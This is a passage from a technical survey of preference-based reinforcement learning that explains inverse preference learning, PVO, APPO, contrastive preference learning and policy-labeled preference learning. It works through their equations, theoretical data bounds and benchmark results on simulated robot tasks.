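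Roy and colleagues consider only single decisions, but the same kind of estimate might be useful for tasks with many steps. If the reference action in each state were the teacher's own action, the score of any other action would be the teacher's advantage. By the performance difference lemma, adding these scores over the states the learner visits would give how much more reward the learner earns than the teacher, without any observed rewards. This would require a known noise level and a teacher who judges each action by the reward they would earn if they took over after it.

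### Results in prompt routing

In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, choosing pairs by their variance often did much better than choosing them at random. When each pair of models had a separate regression, choosing by variance reduced the shortfall substantially in every scenario. Some other methods of selecting informative pairs did worse than random selection. When Roy and colleagues generated preferences that didn't fit the Bradley-Terry model, how the scores were estimated mattered less, but choosing pairs by variance still helped.

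The researchers also replayed three sets of recorded comparisons between language models. The program received only the category of each prompt, such as writing or mathematics. They measured its success by how often its ranking of two models agreed with the recorded preference.

| Dataset | Models | Comparisons used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6 | 100 | Nearly 80% agreement, against slightly better than chance with random pairs |
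| Chatbot Arena | Not stated | Not stated | Substantially better than random pairs |
| LMArena-140K | 5 | 300 | About the same as random pairs, and neither much better than chance |

The MT-Bench result is surprisingly large, because the models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 and even 100 random comparisons should reveal some clear differences. But the program had to estimate 40 scores, five for each of eight categories, so luck may have affected the result a lot in such a short run. The experiments also vary both how the program chooses pairs and how it fits scores, so they don't show how much the correction contributes.

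On LMArena-140K, Roy and colleagues used only the five models with the most data, all of them strong. They suggest that these models were too similar for broad categories to predict which would win. When the two models in every pair are about equally likely to win, the variance rule chooses pairs almost at random, so it helps little.

The rule also compares pairs that can't affect the recommendation. If two models are equally bad, the program compares them as often as it can because they are evenly matched, although neither would ever be the best choice. AURORA avoids this by comparing only actions that might still be the best. Roy and colleagues similarly suggest dropping models from further comparisons once they are clearly worse for a given task.

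## Fitting action values to compared segments: inverse preference learning and PVO

AURORAE depends on a teacher who can forecast what would follow each action. Labels that compare short segments by their partial return contain no such forecast, so the algorithm has to supply it. The two-stage route does this by running reinforcement learning on a reward model's predictions. Inverse preference learning (IPL) drops the reward model and fits action values to the labels directly. Preference-based value optimization (PVO) keeps the reward model but uses it differently to train the action values. Both methods use the Bellman equation in reverse, to compute the rewards that the action values imply.

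### The reward that a value function implies

The Bellman equation normally turns rewards into values. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

This is the implied reward of $Q$, which is the value of an action minus the discounted value of the state it leads to. In the two-state task, the teacher's action value for the detour and state value for state 1 are both 0.5, so the implied reward is 0, which is correct. Under the best policy both values are 3, and the implied reward is again 0. But $Q$ and $V$ must belong to the same policy, because subtracting the best policy's state value from the teacher's action value would give −2.5.

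Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, prove that for a fixed policy and a discount factor below 1, each reward function has exactly one action-value function and each action-value function has exactly one reward function. To see why, list all the state-action pairs and let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities of going from one pair to the next under the policy. Then

$$r = (I - \gamma P)\,Q, \qquad Q = r + \gamma P r + \gamma^2 P^2 r + \dots$$

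The series sums the current reward, the discounted expected reward one step later, and so on. It converges because $\gamma$ is below 1. A program that has the policy and stores $Q$ therefore doesn't need a separate reward model.

### Inverse preference learning

IPL puts the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry model in place of a learned reward. For segments $x$ and $y$,

$$P_Q(x \succ y) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in x} r_Q(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t\in y} r_Q(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

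The program then adjusts $Q$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mu \log P_Q(x\succ y) + (1-\mu)\log P_Q(y \succ x)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_Q(s,a)^2\big].$$

The first part is the usual cross-entropy loss, where $\mu$ is the label. The second part penalises large implied rewards with strength $\lambda$.

The choice of $V$ determines which policy's action values the program learns. If $V$ averaged $Q$ over the teacher's own choices, the fitted $Q$ would estimate the teacher's action value, even though no annotator had to predict what the teacher would do. Hejna and Sadigh want the best policy, so they alternate between fitting $Q$ and moving $V$ towards the value of a better policy. When $V$ changes, $Q$ must also change to imply the same reward. They prove that, for tasks small enough to store every value in a table, each round recovers the same reward under a better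 policy until the policy is optimal.

The proof depends on the penalty because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted preference between equally long segments. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises every action value by 100. Without a penalty, the implied rewards can keep rising, and the action values may never converge. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty by setting $\lambda$ to 0, the score fell from 74 to 10 on one set of recordings of a simulated hopping robot, and from 60 to 5 on a set of recordings of a walking robot.

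The penalty pulls rewards towards 0, although nothing in the labels supports that choice. This can change which policy is best in tasks that can end early, such as the van's deliveries.

IPL and PVO both assume that labels measure partial return. If annotators judge by regret instead, as the delivery experiments suggest, the implied reward becomes an estimate of the optimal advantage, and $V$ no longer shows which states are good.

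### Learning from recorded data

Hejna and Sadigh mainly tested IPL offline, where the program learns from recordings and can't try anything out. A well-known difficulty with offline learning is that the highest-valued action in a state may never appear in the recordings, and its estimated value may be high only because no data corrected it.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline method, avoids this by using only recorded actions. It fits $V$ by expectile regression, which minimises

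$$\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}[Q(s,a) < V(s)]\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2.$$

With $\tau = 0.7$, the loss penalizes setting $V$ too low more than setting it too high. Suppose a state has two equally common recorded actions, worth 0 and 1. An ordinary average gives 0.5, while expectile regression gives 0.7. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action.

IPL's main version combines its loss with IQL and repeats four steps:

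1. Draw some labelled pairs of segments and some unlabelled steps from the recordings.
2. Adjust $Q$ to reduce the loss $\mathcal{L}(Q)$.
3. Adjust $V$ by expectile regression on both kinds of data.
4. Train the policy to imitate recorded actions, giving each a weight of $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$, so that actions with values above $V$ count for more.

### Comparing IPL with reward models

Hejna and Sadigh used eight datasets with 100 or 500 human labels each. Four contain recordings of the simulated hopping and walking robots, and the other four contain recordings of people operating a simulated robot arm to lift a cube or move a can. The methods in the table below all learned their policies with IQL and differed only in the source of the rewards. Preference Transformer is a larger reward model that takes account of the whole segment. The spread is the standard deviation across training runs,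 averaged over the datasets.

| Source of rewards | Average score | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 81.5 | 11.0 |
| Reward model, results from an earlier study | 67.6 | 10.2 |
| Reward model, Hejna and Sadigh's version | 83.7 | 8.2 |
| Preference Transformer | 79.2 | 9.1 |
| IPL | 79.2 | 4.8 |

IPL matched Preference Transformer with less than a tenth of the parameters, and its results varied least between runs. It scored below a well-tuned ordinary reward model, but about four fifths of the gap comes from a single dataset. Hejna and Sadigh attribute the 16-point difference between the two versions of the ordinary reward model to their careful tuning and to training on random parts of each segment. This supports their argument that a separate reward model is another component to tune. It fits the labels poorly if trained for too few steps and overfits if trained for too many,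 and detecting either problem requires setting some labels aside.

The experiments also tested IPL on five Meta-World tasks, in which a simulated robot arm does things like opening a drawer. A script generated 500 to 4,000 labels by comparing true rewards. IPL and the reward model did about equally well on most tasks, but IPL was better at pressing a button once it had at least 1,000 labels. With 4,000 labels, IPL succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the reward model.

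The saving in parameters mattered more with very small networks. With about 14,000 parameters in total and 500 labels, a simplified version of IPL opened the drawer 90% of the time, and the reward-model method 13%. On the button task, however, the small reward-model method was better at every number of labels. Hejna and Sadigh think this task is simple enough for larger networks to overfit.

The main reported weakness of IPL is instability. Its implied reward and policy both keep changing during training, whereas a reward model stays fixed once fitted. Scores often peaked before the end of training and then fell.

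IPL also needs labels to learn about rewards. The unlabelled recordings help fit $V$ and keep the implied rewards small, but the cross-entropy part of the loss uses only labelled pairs. A reward model can score any recording, labelled or not.

### What comparisons reveal about errors

Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, keep the reward model for PVO. Their starting point is that fitting a reward model $\hat r$ to labelled pairs limits its error only for pairs of trajectories. If $r^\ast$ is the true reward and $r(x)$ stands for the total reward of a trajectory $x$, then with high probability

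$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\big(\hat r(x)-\hat r(y) - r^\ast(x) + r^\ast(y)\big)^2\Big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{\kappa^2 \log(|R|/\delta)}{M}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of labelled pairs, $|R|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. The factor $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the link function over the possible differences in return.

The learned reward for a single step can still be badly wrong. Suppose every recorded journey crosses a bridge and later a park. A reward model that scores the bridge 1 too high and the park 1 too low gets every total right, so comparing whole journeys cannot reveal the mistake.

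The usual way to fit $Q$ is to reduce its Bellman error at every step. With a learned reward, this error is

$$e(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \hat r(s,a) - \gamma V(s'),$$

and temporal-difference learning minimises the average of $e^2$. The program then reproduces the reward model's mistakes step by step. In the example, with no discounting, the values of all the states between the bridge and the park come out 1 too low.

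### The value alignment loss

Kang and Oh replace the squared error at each step with one that compares two trajectories, as the labels do. They take the implied reward of $Q$ and require its difference in total between two trajectories to match the reward model's difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{VA} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\big(r_Q(x) - r_Q(y) - \hat r(x) + \hat r(y)\big)^2\Big].$$

Substituting the definition of the implied reward shows how this relates to the Bellman error. For any trajectory, $r_Q(x) - \hat r(x)$ is the sum of $Q - \gamma V(s') - \hat r$ over its steps, which is the sum of its Bellman errors. Therefore

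$$\mathcal{L}_{VA} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t\in x} e(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t\in y} e(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Kang and Oh call this the value alignment loss. In the next table, each trajectory has two steps.

| Bellman errors in $x$ | Bellman errors in $y$ | Sum of squared errors | Value alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
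| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The value alignment loss doesn't penalize errors that cancel within a trajectory or add up to the same total in both trajectories. It is also 0 for a value function with no Bellman error at any step, so PVO allows the usual solution as well as others.

As a result, the overall level of the values is undetermined. Adding 10 to every $Q$ and every $V$ changes the total implied reward of two equally long segments by the same amount. This is harmless when episodes can't end early, because the policy depends only on $Q - V$, where the constant cancels.

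### The PVO algorithm

In practice, PVO works with segments of 25 steps instead of whole trajectories:

1. **Reward model.** Fit $\hat r$ to the labelled pairs with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. With 1,000 labels this takes less than a minute.
2. **State values.** Fit $V$ to $Q$ by expectile regression, with $\tau = 0.7$.
3. **Action values.** Draw pairs of segments from all the recordings, labelled or not, and adjust $Q$ to reduce the value alignment loss.
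4. **Policy.** Imitate the recorded actions with weights $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$ and $\beta = 10$. An action that is 0.1 above $V$ gets a weight of 2.7, and one that is 0.1 below gets 0.37.

The program repeats the last three steps throughout training, which takes two to three hours. Steps 2 and 4 are the same as in IQL, so PVO differs from IQL with a reward model only in how it fits $Q$. PVO has no extra settings to tune.

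The theoretical version learns a model of where each action leads, while this program uses the next state in the recording. When Kang and Oh added a learned model to the program, the results barely changed. Unlike the program, the theoretical version also takes the highest-valued action in each state, whether or not that action appears in the recordings.

### How much data PVO needs

Kang and Oh prove that, to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, the theoretical version needs at most the following numbers of labelled pairs $M$ and unlabelled pairs $N$:

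$$M = O\!\left(\frac{C^2\kappa^2\log(|R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad N = O\!\left(\frac{C^2\,V_{\max}^2H^2\,\big[\log(H|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)+\log(|F|/\delta)\big]}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

$H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. $|\mathcal{P}|$ and $|F|$ are the numbers of candidate models of the environment and candidate value functions. Halving $\varepsilon$ requires four times as much data.

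The factor $\kappa$ can make the bound on the number of labels very large, because comparisons in which one segment is almost always preferred provide little information about how much the returns differ. For the logistic link, $\kappa^2$ is about 90 if returns can differ by at most 2, and about 22,600 if they can differ by up to 5.

The proof uses the fact that the greedy policy for $Q$ is the best policy for the reward that $Q$ implies. It can therefore be worse than the truly best policy only if the implied reward misjudges one of these two policies. The constant $C$ measures how badly the implied reward can misjudge a policy when it is accurate on the recordings. It is the largest possible ratio of two errors in the implied reward. The first is the average error when one trajectory comes from a new policy and the other from the recordings, and the second is the typical error when both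 come from the recordings. The new policy can be any policy that is greedy for some candidate value function.

This assumption is demanding because $C$ can be enormous if the candidates include value functions that would send a robot to states that aren't in the recordings. The practical program partly avoids the problem by imitating recorded actions, but the theorem doesn't cover that step.

### APPO and the cost of caution

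Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier proposed a more cautious method called APPO. It needs recordings that cover only the best policy. APPO treats learning as a game between a policy and a value function. In each round, it chooses the $Q$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t Q(s_t,\pi) - Q(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\big|r_Q(x)-r_Q(y)-\hat r(x)+\hat r(y)\big|\Big],$$

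where the states and actions come from the recordings and $Q(s,\pi)$ is the average value of the learner's choices. By the performance difference lemma, the first term is the learner's gain over the policy that made the recordings, according to the reward that $Q$ implies. Minimising it selects the values least favourable to the learner, while the second term, an absolute-value version of the value alignment loss, keeps them close to the reward model. The policy then shifts probability towards actions with high $Q$, and the next round begins. A policy that looks good only because the recordings reveal little about it will do badly in this game.

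APPO's bound on labelled pairs also grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Its bound on unlabelled pairs grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 16. This rate is higher because the number of rounds must grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the guarantee has to hold for every policy those rounds could produce. Unlabelled recordings are usually much cheaper than labels, so PVO's better rate may matter less than it seems.

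### Do the recordings have to cover whole trajectories?

Kang and Oh also describe coverage of whole trajectories as essential for offline learning from preferences, citing Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. There are two common ways to measure coverage. If $B$ is the policy that made the recordings and $\pi$ is the policy we want to learn, then

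$$C_{\text{step}} = \max_{t,s,a} \frac{\Pr_\pi(s_t=s,a_t=a)}{\Pr_B(s_t=s,a_t=a)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}} = \max_{x} \frac{\Pr_\pi(x)}{\Pr_B(x)}.$$

Suppose a task consists of pressing one of two buttons ten times, and the recordings come from random presses. For a policy that always presses A, $C_{\text{step}}$ is 2, because half the recorded presses at each step are A. $C_{\text{traj}}$ is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, because one recording in 1,024 contains ten presses of A. With 25 presses, $C_{\text{traj}}$ would be about 34 million.

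Zhan and colleagues prove that a small $C_{\text{step}}$ is not always enough, even with unlimited labels. In a two-press version of the task, for example, the recordings might contain only A then B, and B then A. Each button would then appear half the time at each step, but comparing these two sequences wouldn't show whether A then A is better than both.

Such recordings can't come from a policy that chooses each press independently of the previous one, because that policy would also produce A then A. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution of trajectories, including a different one for each trajectory in a pair. Later papers reach a more favourable conclusion when all the recordings come from a single policy that depends only on the current state.

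Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study recordings that come with only a total reward. They fit a reward for each step to these totals and prove that its error in predicting any policy's return is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}\,\log(|R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of recordings. One can then fill in the missing rewards and run any offline algorithm on the result. They extend this to preference labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

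Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, sharpen the result. They prove that about $H^4 C_{\text{step}}/\varepsilon^2$ labelled pairs are enough, apart from constants that depend on the link function, and that the recordings need to cover only the best policy. They also prove that no method can improve on the $H^4$ when the labels are noisy total rewards. With a reward at every step, the lower limit is $H^3$, so having only one label per trajectory adds a factor of $H$.

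Ren and Xie's algorithm fits a reward and a value function together, using the ordinary squared Bellman error at each step. Kang and Oh state in their conference slides that standard temporal-difference learning gives no bound on the amount of data needed. Ren and Xie show that a per-step error can give one if a single policy made the recordings and the candidate value functions can represent the result of a Bellman update for every candidate reward. This result weakens the theoretical case for PVO. PVO doesn't need the second condition, but it does need a model of the environment and wider coverage.

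| Method | Labelled pairs | Unlabelled pairs | What the recordings must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPO | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | Trajectories of the best policy |
| PVO | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Every policy that could be greedy, measured on pairs of trajectories |
| Ren and Xie | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | None beyond the labelled pairs | States and actions of the best policy |

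Annotators can compare single actions instead of trajectories. Zhan and colleagues show that if annotators compare actions by their optimal action values, and near-ties between actions are rare, the recordings need to cover only the states that the best policy visits and the actions available there. However, the annotators again have to predict what would happen after each action.

### Benchmark results

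Kang and Oh tested PVO on eight Meta-World tasks, with 500 and 1,000 labels each. They chose recordings on which training with random or constant rewards fails, which avoids the problem Shin and colleagues found in other standard datasets. The "medium-replay" recordings come from programs that were still learning, and the "medium-expert" recordings mix skilled behaviour with random actions and attempts at other tasks. Kang and Oh also tested PVO on three simulated walking and running tasks from another benchmark, DMControl.

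| Recordings | PVO | IQL with a reward model | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World medium-replay, success | 67.6% | 56.3% | 55.0% |
| Meta-World medium-expert, success | 70.5% | 62.8% | 24.2% |
| DMControl, average return | 509 | 484 | 337 |

On the medium-replay recordings, PVO beat IQL in 14 of the 16 combinations of task and number of labels. Preference Transformer averaged 39.8% and IPL 26.9%, far behind an ordinary reward model. Those two figures come from another group's experiments, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap. IPL may also have scored lower because it cannot learn about rewards from the many unlabelled segments.

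The medium-expert results are less convincing. IQL did better than PVO in nine of the 16 combinations and tied with it in one. PVO has the higher average, but nearly nine tenths of its lead comes from one task, turning a dial, where PVO succeeded about 75% of the time and IQL about 20%.

Kang and Oh describe PVO as more stable than the other methods. It was more stable across tasks, rarely failing where another method succeeded, but not across repeated runs of the same task. On the medium-replay recordings, the standard deviation between runs averaged 9.4 points for PVO, 8.4 for IQL and 11.0 for APPO.

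A script also labelled every pair by the segments' true returns, so the labels matched the partial-return assumption. The experiments therefore don't test how well PVO works when people give credit for where a segment leads.

### Changing only the loss

The comparison with IQL isolates the effect of the value alignment loss fairly well, because the networks and other training steps are the same. With 1,000 labels on the medium-replay recordings, replacing the temporal-difference loss with this loss raised average success from 58.8% to 69.1%. Kang and Oh made the same replacement in two other offline methods, XQL and TD3+BC, and both improved substantially. TD3+BC trains its policy differently from IQL, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one algorithm.

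Kang and Oh suggest that temporal-difference learning amplifies the reward model's errors by passing them from each state to the ones before it, while the value alignment loss spreads them over the trajectory. They didn't test this hypothesis separately. A test could add known errors to an otherwise correct reward model, some that cancel within a segment and some that don't. If the hypothesis is right, PVO's advantage should be larger for the errors that cancel.

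## Storing the advantage in the policy: contrastive preference learning and its successors

IPL and PVO train a value function alongside a policy, while contrastive preference learning (CPL) trains only a policy. CPL's policy still provides value estimates because, in one common version of reinforcement learning, the probabilities of an optimal policy determine the optimal advantages.

### Why log-probabilities are advantages

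In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, the learner earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where the temperature $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. In each state, the best policy maximises $\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,[Q^*(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a|s)]$, with probabilities that add up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero shows that $Q^*(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a|s)$ must be the same for every action. That common amount is the state value, so

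$$\alpha\log\pi^*(a|s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a), \qquad V^*(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, credit this identity to work by Brian Ziebart in 2010. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) states it for language models that choose one token at a time. In the two-state task with $\alpha = 1$, it gives the following figures:

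| State | Action | Action value | State value | Advantage | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | 1 | 3.20 | −2.20 | 0.11 |
| 0 | Detour | 3.08 | 3.20 | −0.12 | 0.89 |
| 1 | Left | 0.5 | 3.08 | −2.58 | 0.08 |
| 1 | Right | 3 | 3.08 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

The state values are slightly above 3 because they include the bonus. Even the best action has a negative advantage, since always taking it would forgo the bonus. Summed along each path, the advantages total −0.20 for detour followed by right and −2.20 for safe. This difference of 2 equals the difference between the paths' returns.

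### The loss

Hejna and colleagues assume that annotators judge segments by regret under an optimal policy, the model that predicted people's answers better in the delivery experiments. A segment's score is then the discounted sum of its optimal advantages. Replacing each advantage with the policy's log-probability gives the CPL loss for a preferred segment $x^+$ and a rejected segment $x^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{t\in x^+}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t) \;-\; \alpha\sum_{t\in x^-}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big)\Big].$$

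Contrastive preference learning uses the usual cross-entropy loss, with scores computed from the policy. Training makes the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected segments. It uses no reward model, no Bellman equation and no trial runs. Direct preference optimisation is the special case in which the segments are one step long and start in the same state.

A policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the advantages stored in it automatically satisfy $\sum_a e^{A(s,a)/\alpha} = 1$ in every state. A separate network trained to output advantages would have to meet the same condition, which is very hard to enforce when the actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints. The condition also removes the unknown constant that comparisons otherwise leave in each state. With a finite set of actions, every log-probability is zero or less, so the scores can't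 contain the positive loops that could trap the delivery van.

Hejna and colleagues prove that the log-probabilities of any policy $\pi$ that CPL learns are the optimal advantages for some reward function. That reward can be $\alpha\log\pi$ itself, because the learner's objective then becomes a penalty for differing from $\pi$, which makes $\pi$ the best policy. With unlimited labels that follow the regret model exactly, the policy is also optimal for the annotator's own reward plus the randomness bonus.

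### The conservative term

With limited data, many policies fit equally well. Suppose a state has three actions, annotators have compared only the first two, and each won half the time. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the same loss as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, although the second policy mostly takes an action nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues discourage this by multiplying the rejected segment's total by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

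$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{t\in x^+}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t) \;-\; \lambda\,\alpha\sum_{t\in x^-}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big)\Big].$$

Raising the log-probabilities of both segments equally now lowers the loss, so training favours policies that make the recorded actions more likely. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the loss in the example is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second.

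This correction distorts the value estimates. In state 1 of the two-state task, right is better than left by 2.5. With unlimited labels and $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is lowest when the policy goes right 97% of the time instead of 92%, and its log-probabilities then imply a gap of about 3.5. The order is still correct, but recovering the true size of the gap requires accounting for $\lambda$.

### Results with a robot arm

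Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six Meta-World tasks. For each task, they recorded 2,500 episodes of a partly trained policy and cut 64-step segments from them. A program labelled pairs of segments by regret, using the action values of another policy that always succeeded. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over the six tasks. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had 3.84 million extra steps of practice.

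| Data | Imitating preferred segments | IQL with a reward model | PPO | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 segments, every pair compared | 51.3 | 56.2 | 59.9 | 66.6 |
| The same, from camera images | 53.3 | 61.5 | not tested | 64.5 |
| 20,000 segments in 10,000 pairs | 51.4 | 63.1 | 59.6 | 67.9 |
| The same, from camera images | 53.9 | 64.9 | not tested | 65.4 |

CPL had the highest average on every dataset, though with images and few comparisons its lead over IQL was negligible. On images it trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for IQL, and used less than a quarter of the parameters. More comparisons per segment improved CPL on five of the six tasks but sometimes made IQL worse. Comparing every pair among 2,500 segments takes about 3.1 million labels, which is practical only if a program supplies them or someone ranks the segments.

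The labels followed CPL's preference model, just as the labels in the PVO experiments followed partial return. We can't tell from either set of results which method would work better with people. CPL also assumes that we know how heavily the annotator discounts the future.

Producing the labels revealed a problem with the identity in practice. Hejna and colleagues compared four ways of calculating a segment's regret that should agree in theory. One adds up the trained policy's log-probabilities, and another runs the policy from the states in the segment and records what happens. These two agreed on 72% of pairs in a bin-picking task but on only 44%, which is worse than chance, in a task where the policy sweeps an object into a hole. The policy succeeded every time, yet its log-probabilities were an unreliable measure of regret. An optimal policy's probabilities contain the advantages exactly,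 but a trained network only approximates that policy, and it can succeed at a task despite large errors in how unlikely it makes the bad actions.

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL with human labels on four of the walking and hopping datasets from the IPL experiments. CPL averaged 84.8, compared with 80.1 for IQL with an ordinary reward model and 88.1 for Preference Transformer. It was far ahead on one hopping dataset and far behind on one walking dataset, where a single person had labelled the segments by rules planned in advance. The researchers suspect that those rules didn't resemble regret. Because each dataset had only 100 or 500 human labels, they first had to train a model to predict which segment the person would prefer and use its predictions as extra labels, so CPL learned mostly from predicted labels.

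A variant replaces $\log\pi$ with $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which rewards staying close to a reference policy instead of staying random. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, use this score for two kinds of label. The CPL loss trains the score on preferences, and a second loss raises it for segments that annotators marked as safe and lowers it for unsafe ones. On simulated control tasks, their method outperformed earlier ones, including some that had the true rewards and safety costs.

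### When different policies made the segments

CPL scores each action as if an optimal policy would take over after it. But recordings usually come from suboptimal policies, and an annotator may judge an action by what the policy that took it does next. In the two-state task, that difference reverses the majority preference between safe and the detour. CPL has only one score for the detour, so it has to treat the disagreement as noise. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem likelihood mismatch.

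Their method, PPL, records which policy $B$ produced each segment and changes the score of an action from $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ to

$$Q^B(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

If $B$ is the teacher, this is the teacher's action value minus the optimal state value. PPL still stores only a policy, because Cho and colleagues prove that the difference between the two action values depends only on how the two policies behave later:

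$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^B(s,a) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_B\Big[\sum_{l\ge1}\gamma^l\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(B(\cdot|s_l)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(B\,\|\,\pi^*) = \sum_a B(a)\log\frac{B(a)}{\pi^*(a)}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far $B$ is from $\pi^*$. In the expectation, actions after the first are drawn from $B$. The new score is therefore $\alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$ minus the right-hand side.

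In the two-state task, the teacher always goes left in state 1, where the optimal policy does so with probability 0.076. The divergence is $\log(1/0.076) = 2.58$, so the detour's score falls from −0.12 to −2.70. Safe ends the task, so its score stays at −2.20. Safe now leads by 0.5, the same margin as under the teacher's action values. Labels about the teacher and labels about an optimal policy can then both fit the same $\pi^*$.

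Calculating the extra term exactly would require running $B$ many times from every step, so PPL uses the next few steps of the recorded segment as a single run. This pulls the learner towards the policy behind the preferred segment and away from the policy behind the rejected one. When the policy behind a segment is unknown, PPL assumes one that always takes the recorded actions.

Cho and colleagues used the same six tasks but made new recordings. Some came from one policy that succeeded about half the time, and others came from a mix of that policy and another that succeeded about a fifth of the time. The table again gives average success in percent.

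| Recordings | Imitating preferred segments | IQL with a reward model | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, every pair compared | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| One policy, one comparison per segment | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Two policies, every pair compared | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Two policies, one comparison per segment | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

PPL's lead over CPL was 17 to 21 points with one policy and 23 to 26 with two. This increase fits the explanation, as does the finding that guessing the policy instead of recording it lowered performance only a little with one policy but a lot with two. However, most of the lead was present with just one policy. On Hejna and colleagues' original data, which also came from one partly trained policy per task, the two methods performed about equally, averaging 65% and 64% on one dataset and 63% and 62% on the other. Cho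 and colleagues kept the steps after each success, which the original data left out, and their labels were probably noisier. Those differences may matter as much as the number of policies.

Their labels also came from the action values of a policy that always succeeded, following Hejna and colleagues' procedure. Such labels assume an optimal continuation, as CPL does. The results are therefore evidence that the extra term helps training, but not that annotators judge a segment by the policy that produced it.

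The reason to record the policy is clearer for language models that solve problems in steps. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that developers often label a reasoning step by having a model finish the solution many times and counting the correct answers. That count measures the step's action value under the model that finished the solution, and a better model might have recovered from a poor step. Their method, RePO, applies PPL's score with a reference policy, and they report consistent gains on mathematical benchmarks and human preference data.

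### Two actions in one state

Dual-Feedback Actor (DFA), the method of Khorasani and colleagues, applies the idea to the simplest labels, a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$ in the same state. It models the preference as

$$P_\pi(a^+\succ a^-\mid s) = \frac{\pi(a^+|s)^{\eta}}{\pi(a^+|s)^{\eta}+\pi(a^-|s)^{\eta}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\pi(a^+\succ a^-\mid s)\big],$$

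where $\eta$ is a setting the researcher chooses. This is the CPL loss for segments one step long, with $\eta$ in place of $\alpha$.

Their theorem assumes that annotators prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(\beta[Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,b)])$, where $Q^*$ is the optimal action value with the randomness bonus and $\beta$ measures how consistent the annotators are. It also assumes that every pair of actions is equally likely to come up and that the policy can set each probability freely. The loss then has a single minimum,

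$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{(\beta/\eta)\,Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{(\beta/\eta)\,Q^*(s,b)}}.$$

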